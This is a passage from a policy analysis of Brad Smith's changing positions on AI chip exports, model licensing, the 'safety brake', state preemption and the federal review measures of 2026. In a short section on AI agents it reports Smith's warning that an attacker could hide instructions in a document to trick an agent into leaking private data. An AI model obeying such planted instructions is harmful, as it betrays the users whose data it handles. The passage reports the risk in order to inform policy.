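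Microsoft's largest test of the new policy was in the UAE, where Smith announced in November 2025 that the company would spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, and in September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. If Microsoft counted as the Diffusion Rule did, the total comes to about 26,000 H100s, or half of one country's cap. With universal approval, these chips would not have counted towards that cap, and Microsoft's own limit would have been 7 percent of its worldwide computing power. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 H100-class chips in 2024 alone, and 7 percent of those is 34,000. So the rule Smith opposed would probably have allowed all the chips Microsoft had been licensed to ship to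 the UAE by the end of 2025.

It would have been much more restrictive for the larger plan that Trump and the UAE's president announced a week after the hearing, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports said the UAE was expected to import up to 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. By July 2026 the regulations included a special list of approved recipients in the country, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*.

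The administration later loosened controls on China further than any of the witnesses had asked. In April 2025 it had stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It allowed them again that summer, and Nvidia and Su's company, AMD, agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from such chips. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100 in processing and has more memory, in return for a 25 percent share. The Commerce Department's terms, published in January 2026, required sellers to show that American buyers would still have enough chips. They also capped the volume for China at half of what the seller supplied in the United States, which still allowed large sales. The United States had dropped its caps for Switzerland and India eight months earlier.

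In autumn 2025 Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence act. Microsoft's position was compatible with Smith's testimony, which asked for exports to trusted operators and did not ask for sales to China. The position also suited Microsoft's commercial interests, since Microsoft buys chips, competes with Chinese cloud providers and would itself be one of the trusted operators.

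A broader replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around chip export controls. Nextgov's Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Because of the risk of diversion, they also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with an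 American parent.

The new rule is close to what Smith proposed, but it is stricter in one respect. He had asked for safeguards against the Chinese military and other wrong users, whereas the rule covers Chinese companies in general. The exception for American companies should spare Microsoft much of the burden. But companies from Singapore and Indonesia, which Smith had listed among the friendly countries treated badly by the Biden rule, again face a licence requirement that their competitors in Japan do not. His worry about reliability also applies to AI models, since in June 2026 Washington used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of them for several weeks.

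### Who uses Chinese models

In January 2026 Microsoft researchers published estimates of DeepSeek's share of AI use by country in the second half of 2025. It was 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Sanctions or the companies' own decisions keep most American services out of the last three countries, so the figures support Su's point that people take what is available. In several African countries, where American services were mostly available, DeepSeek's share was between roughly a tenth and a fifth, well above its level in Europe or North America. The researchers attribute this partly to DeepSeek's app being free.

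Smith used the findings to warn that American companies were losing ground outside the West. Microsoft has an interest in that warning. Such estimates also probably understate the use of Chinese models, because they miss people who run downloaded models on their own machines. A larger problem for his 2025 argument is that DeepSeek reached Ethiopia and Zimbabwe as a free app and download, without China exporting any chips. Raising those countries' chip caps would not have stopped it. American companies would have had to compete on price or offer good open models of their own.

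## Safety and regulation in 2023 and 2025

Smith also asked for light regulation, a change from his earlier position. In May 2025 he warned senators against requiring companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. In September 2023 he had urged a different Senate committee to require licenses for companies that build the most capable models.

### The licences Smith wanted in 2023

On 12 September 2023 Smith testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The two senators had just published an outline for an AI law that would have an independent body license and audit developers. Smith supported the licensing in his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023). He said Microsoft already tested its own models, but the risks were too serious and too poorly understood to address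 through "self-regulation alone".

Smith argued that the most capable models are hard to predict because developers often learn a model's limits only once people use it. A licensed developer might therefore have to notify the government before a large training run, check the model for dangerous abilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test it before release. Regulators might also control how the company released it. He wanted these rules to apply only to a small class of models. Translation software would need no new law, and a bank that used AI to assess mortgage applicants would only have to obey existing discrimination laws.

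He proposed a separate rule for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the power grid or traffic systems. This was the "safety brake", which he compared to the device Elisha Otis invented to catch a falling elevator. The rule had four parts:

1. Regulators would define which systems needed a brake, starting with partly autonomous ones that ran large networks and could do widespread harm if they failed.
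2. Developers would have to build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the AI off.
3. The operator, such as a power company, would have to test the system regularly and prove that people could still control it.
4. The AI could run only in a licensed data centre, which would offer a second way to stop it if the first one failed.

To get that licence, a data centre operator would have to meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity. It would also have "know your customer" duties, which Smith borrowed from banking, where they help catch money launderers. A cloud company would have to know who was using a powerful model on its computers, at least for sensitive purposes.

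Altman had testified to the same subcommittee earlier, in May 2023, and proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as a time when OpenAI openly advocated licensing and governments were gathering for a summit on AI safety.

Congress never passed the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. In October 2023, President Biden adopted a small part of it by executive order, requiring the leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). When Smith returned to the Senate that May, the federal government no longer required any of the testing he had described.

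### Pre-approval and pre-release reviews

Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be if America followed Europe into a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed, and said the country had to be very careful to avoid pre-approval requirements, including at the state level, because they "would really slow innovation".

Cruz's American example was California's SB 1047, which he likened to a department of motor vehicles for AI models and described as "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, which is close to Smith's safety brake. It would not have required state approval before release. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii then said that he didn't think anyone, even on the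 Democratic side, was proposing European-style pre-approval. The closest recent proposal from senators was the licensing Smith had endorsed in 2023, but nobody at the hearing asked him about that.

In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Smith said yes and, according to both the GovInfo and Tech Policy Press transcripts, added that the industry would grow if the federal government could lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews".

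At the same hearing, Smith opposed pre-approval and favoured a federal lead on pre-release reviews. The two positions are compatible if the government may examine a model but may not block its release. Smith did not say whether a bad review could stop a release, which would make the review a form of pre-approval.

### What remained of safety

The word "safety" appears 32 times in Smith's written testimony from 2023 and not at all in his written testimony from 2025. The count exaggerates the change, because the first hearing was about regulating AI and the second was about beating China. The 2025 testimony also mentions responsible practices and the need for foreign customers to trust American products. However, it doesn't mention the dangers that Smith had told Congress to prioritise, though it does discuss high school shop classes and a trial at the Texas transport department.

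Smith kept more of his earlier position in his answers to questions. When Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, Smith, Su and Intrator said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it", though he allowed that it could help. Smith said that industry usually drafts standards and NIST adopts them later. He also gave Senator Young a good reason to act. The United States had never passed a national privacy law, he said, so most sizeable American companies now follow Europe's rules even at home. "You must do something," Smith said, although he warned that a government can also act before the right standards have emerged.

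Smith was more specific in his written answers. He told Cantwell that even companies did not agree on which AI risks were most likely or how to test for them, and he suggested that NIST work out how to judge whether a test is scientifically valid. He also backed the government's AI testing centre. Cantwell had called it the AI Safety Institute, but by the time Smith replied, the administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Altman was more positive about NIST in writing to Cantwell than he had been at the hearing. He said its work on measurement could give companies a shared vocabulary for safety.

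Smith's view on labels for AI-made images and recordings had hardly changed. In 2023 he said the law could require labels where there was a serious risk of deception. In 2025 he told Schatz that a labelling regime would generally help consumers, and described C2PA, an industry standard that records where a file came from and whether AI made it. He also told Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that some uses of people's likenesses should probably be illegal.

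When Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how Microsoft checked its Copilot products, Smith pointed to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint board with OpenAI. Microsoft has a second board for its own applications, and teams that attack a product to find its faults. These are real checks, but the companies run them, and they have failed at least once. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the joint board approved it.

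Hickenlooper then asked Altman whether voluntary evaluations by independent experts could help confirm a company's own tests. Altman said outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. Hickenlooper asked Smith if he would add anything, and Smith said "No." In 2023 Smith had wanted outside testing to be a condition of a licence, and the question gave him an obvious chance to say whether he still thought voluntary testing was insufficient. But a one-word answer in a long hearing is weak evidence of whether his view had changed.

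Smith's move from compulsory to voluntary rules is clearest in a written answer about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware had asked how to protect them from attack. Smith reported that more than 230,000 organisations had used a Microsoft tool to build agents and automations. He warned that an attacker might hide instructions in a document and trick an agent into leaking private data, or that one hacked warehouse robot might disrupt a whole supply chain. He added that such systems often run without direct human oversight. He recommended voluntary cybersecurity standards, although in 2023 he had wanted the law to require an off switch for very similar systems, at least where they controlled infrastructure.

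Smith told Markey in writing that AI needs "thoughtful, risk-based guardrails". As an example of Microsoft's own work, he described a tool for building chatbots, whose citations had improved from 85 to 90 percent accuracy. That improvement is useful to customers, but it has little to do with the dangerous abilities he had wanted regulators to look for.

Senators brought up larger dangers mostly in passing. Tim Sheehy joked that knowing the four witnesses were "behind the wheel" helped him sleep better about Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Klobuchar quoted a columnist who could not tell whether AI was leading to heaven or hell. John Fetterman asked Altman about the singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself so fast that people could no longer follow or predict it. Altman replied that AI tools were starting to help create their successors, and that this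 called for "humility and some caution". Smith mentioned catastrophic misuse only when he set out his conditions for chip exports.

### Retreat or correction

Critics thought the companies had dropped their own warnings once those warnings became inconvenient. The reasons Smith gave for licensing in 2023 still applied in 2025. Models had become more capable, and Smith himself wrote that the industry still lacked agreed ways to test them. But the politics had changed, because a new president had made opposition to AI regulation part of his programme. Microsoft's heavy spending on data centres also made any delay more expensive.

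Supporters of light regulation thought the 2023 proposals had been premature. Nobody knew which tests a model should have to pass to earn a licence, so a law might have fixed the wrong ones. Licensing also suits large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, better than start-ups or developers who give their models away. On this view, a company that stops supporting licensing gives up a possible advantage over smaller rivals. Smith had noted in 2023 that the effect on open models needed thought. Altman pointed to a drawback of slower rules, saying that OpenAI often launched a feature everywhere except Europe and a few other countries. DeepSeek had meanwhile shown that Chinese developers were close behind.

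The supporters have a fair case against a full licensing system in 2023, but it is less convincing as a defence of dropping the other proposals. A power company can install an off switch and practise using it without a settled science of AI testing, and a cloud company can identify its customers without one. Smith gave no reason for leaving out these narrower proposals.

Smith's economic views changed less. In 2023 he already argued that countries gain most by adopting a technology quickly, though his example then was the printing press, which Germany invented and the Dutch and English put to better use. He wrote of adopting AI both rapidly and responsibly, and said America's existing safety work put it in a good position to do so. His 2025 conditions for chip exports, which include trusted operators, security standards and limits on who may use the computers, also resemble the data centre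 licence he proposed in 2023. Data centres abroad, such as one in Abu Dhabi, would have to meet these conditions to get American chips, but Smith no longer asked for a licence for data centres in the United States.

### The fight over state laws

The argument for preemption is that a developer sells the same AI model in every state. Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. Intrator worried about building an expensive data centre in a state that later restricted its use. Smith made a similar point about privacy in writing, citing an estimate that a patchwork of state laws would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years.

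Preemption removes state rules at once, but Congress may never pass the federal rules meant to replace them. In Smith's own example, Microsoft began asking for a national privacy law in 2005, and Congress had still not passed one twenty years later. If Congress had banned state AI laws for ten years and similarly failed to pass a federal law, no government in the country would have been carrying out the safety reviews that Smith wanted the federal government to lead.

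The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation two weeks after the hearing, as part of Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. In June 2025 the press reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to approve it, although Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that such a ban would hold AI back. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Some Republicans had turned against it, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices.

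Supporters tried again that autumn, but the annual defence act passed without preemption. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* found the parties still divided over whether several other technology bills should override state law. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept laws he considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order mostly put pressure on legislators. California and New York passed laws anyway that require large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. CSIS sees some consensus emerging on this approach, and complying with a patchwork of state laws costs less as those laws become more alike.

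In 2026 the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, proposed a narrower trade. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years while setting federal rules for the most powerful models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of such models, but thought its preemption so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

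### Approval without a law

Bullock dates the change in the White House to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to hack software. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed AI's security risks and focused on stopping state laws.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told security agencies to build a secret test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a process for developers to volunteer models for review. The government could have access to those models for up to 30 days before release, and the order said it created no licensing requirement.

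Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Late in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

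Observers on the right and left described the result in similar terms. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called it a de facto pre-approval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress said the framework was voluntary "in name only", and noted that the administration had reportedly finished it in August without making it public. A Lawfare analysis in October also concluded that the government was in practice licensing models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release, and suggested that the ban probably had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with the model's dangers.

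Smith's 2023 plan would have been easier for companies to work under than the restrictions of June 2026. Congress would have defined in a public law which developers needed a licence, and an independent body would have applied it. In June 2026, a developer could learn three days after launching a model that it was unacceptable, from a department that had published no test. Smith had told Cantwell in 2025 that "clear and consistent policies" let companies make long-term investments. Officials had no law on AI models to apply, so they used existing export controls, and the resulting system was neither light nor predictable. Stratfor warned that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, as Smith and Altman had said of pre-approval.

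By the autumn Congress was again considering the kind of law that Smith had once supported. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill in September. The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking for compulsory standards set by the government, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

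Three serious bills were before Congress by 4 December, and none of them would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Without waiting for Congress, a White House body called the SI Force had given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
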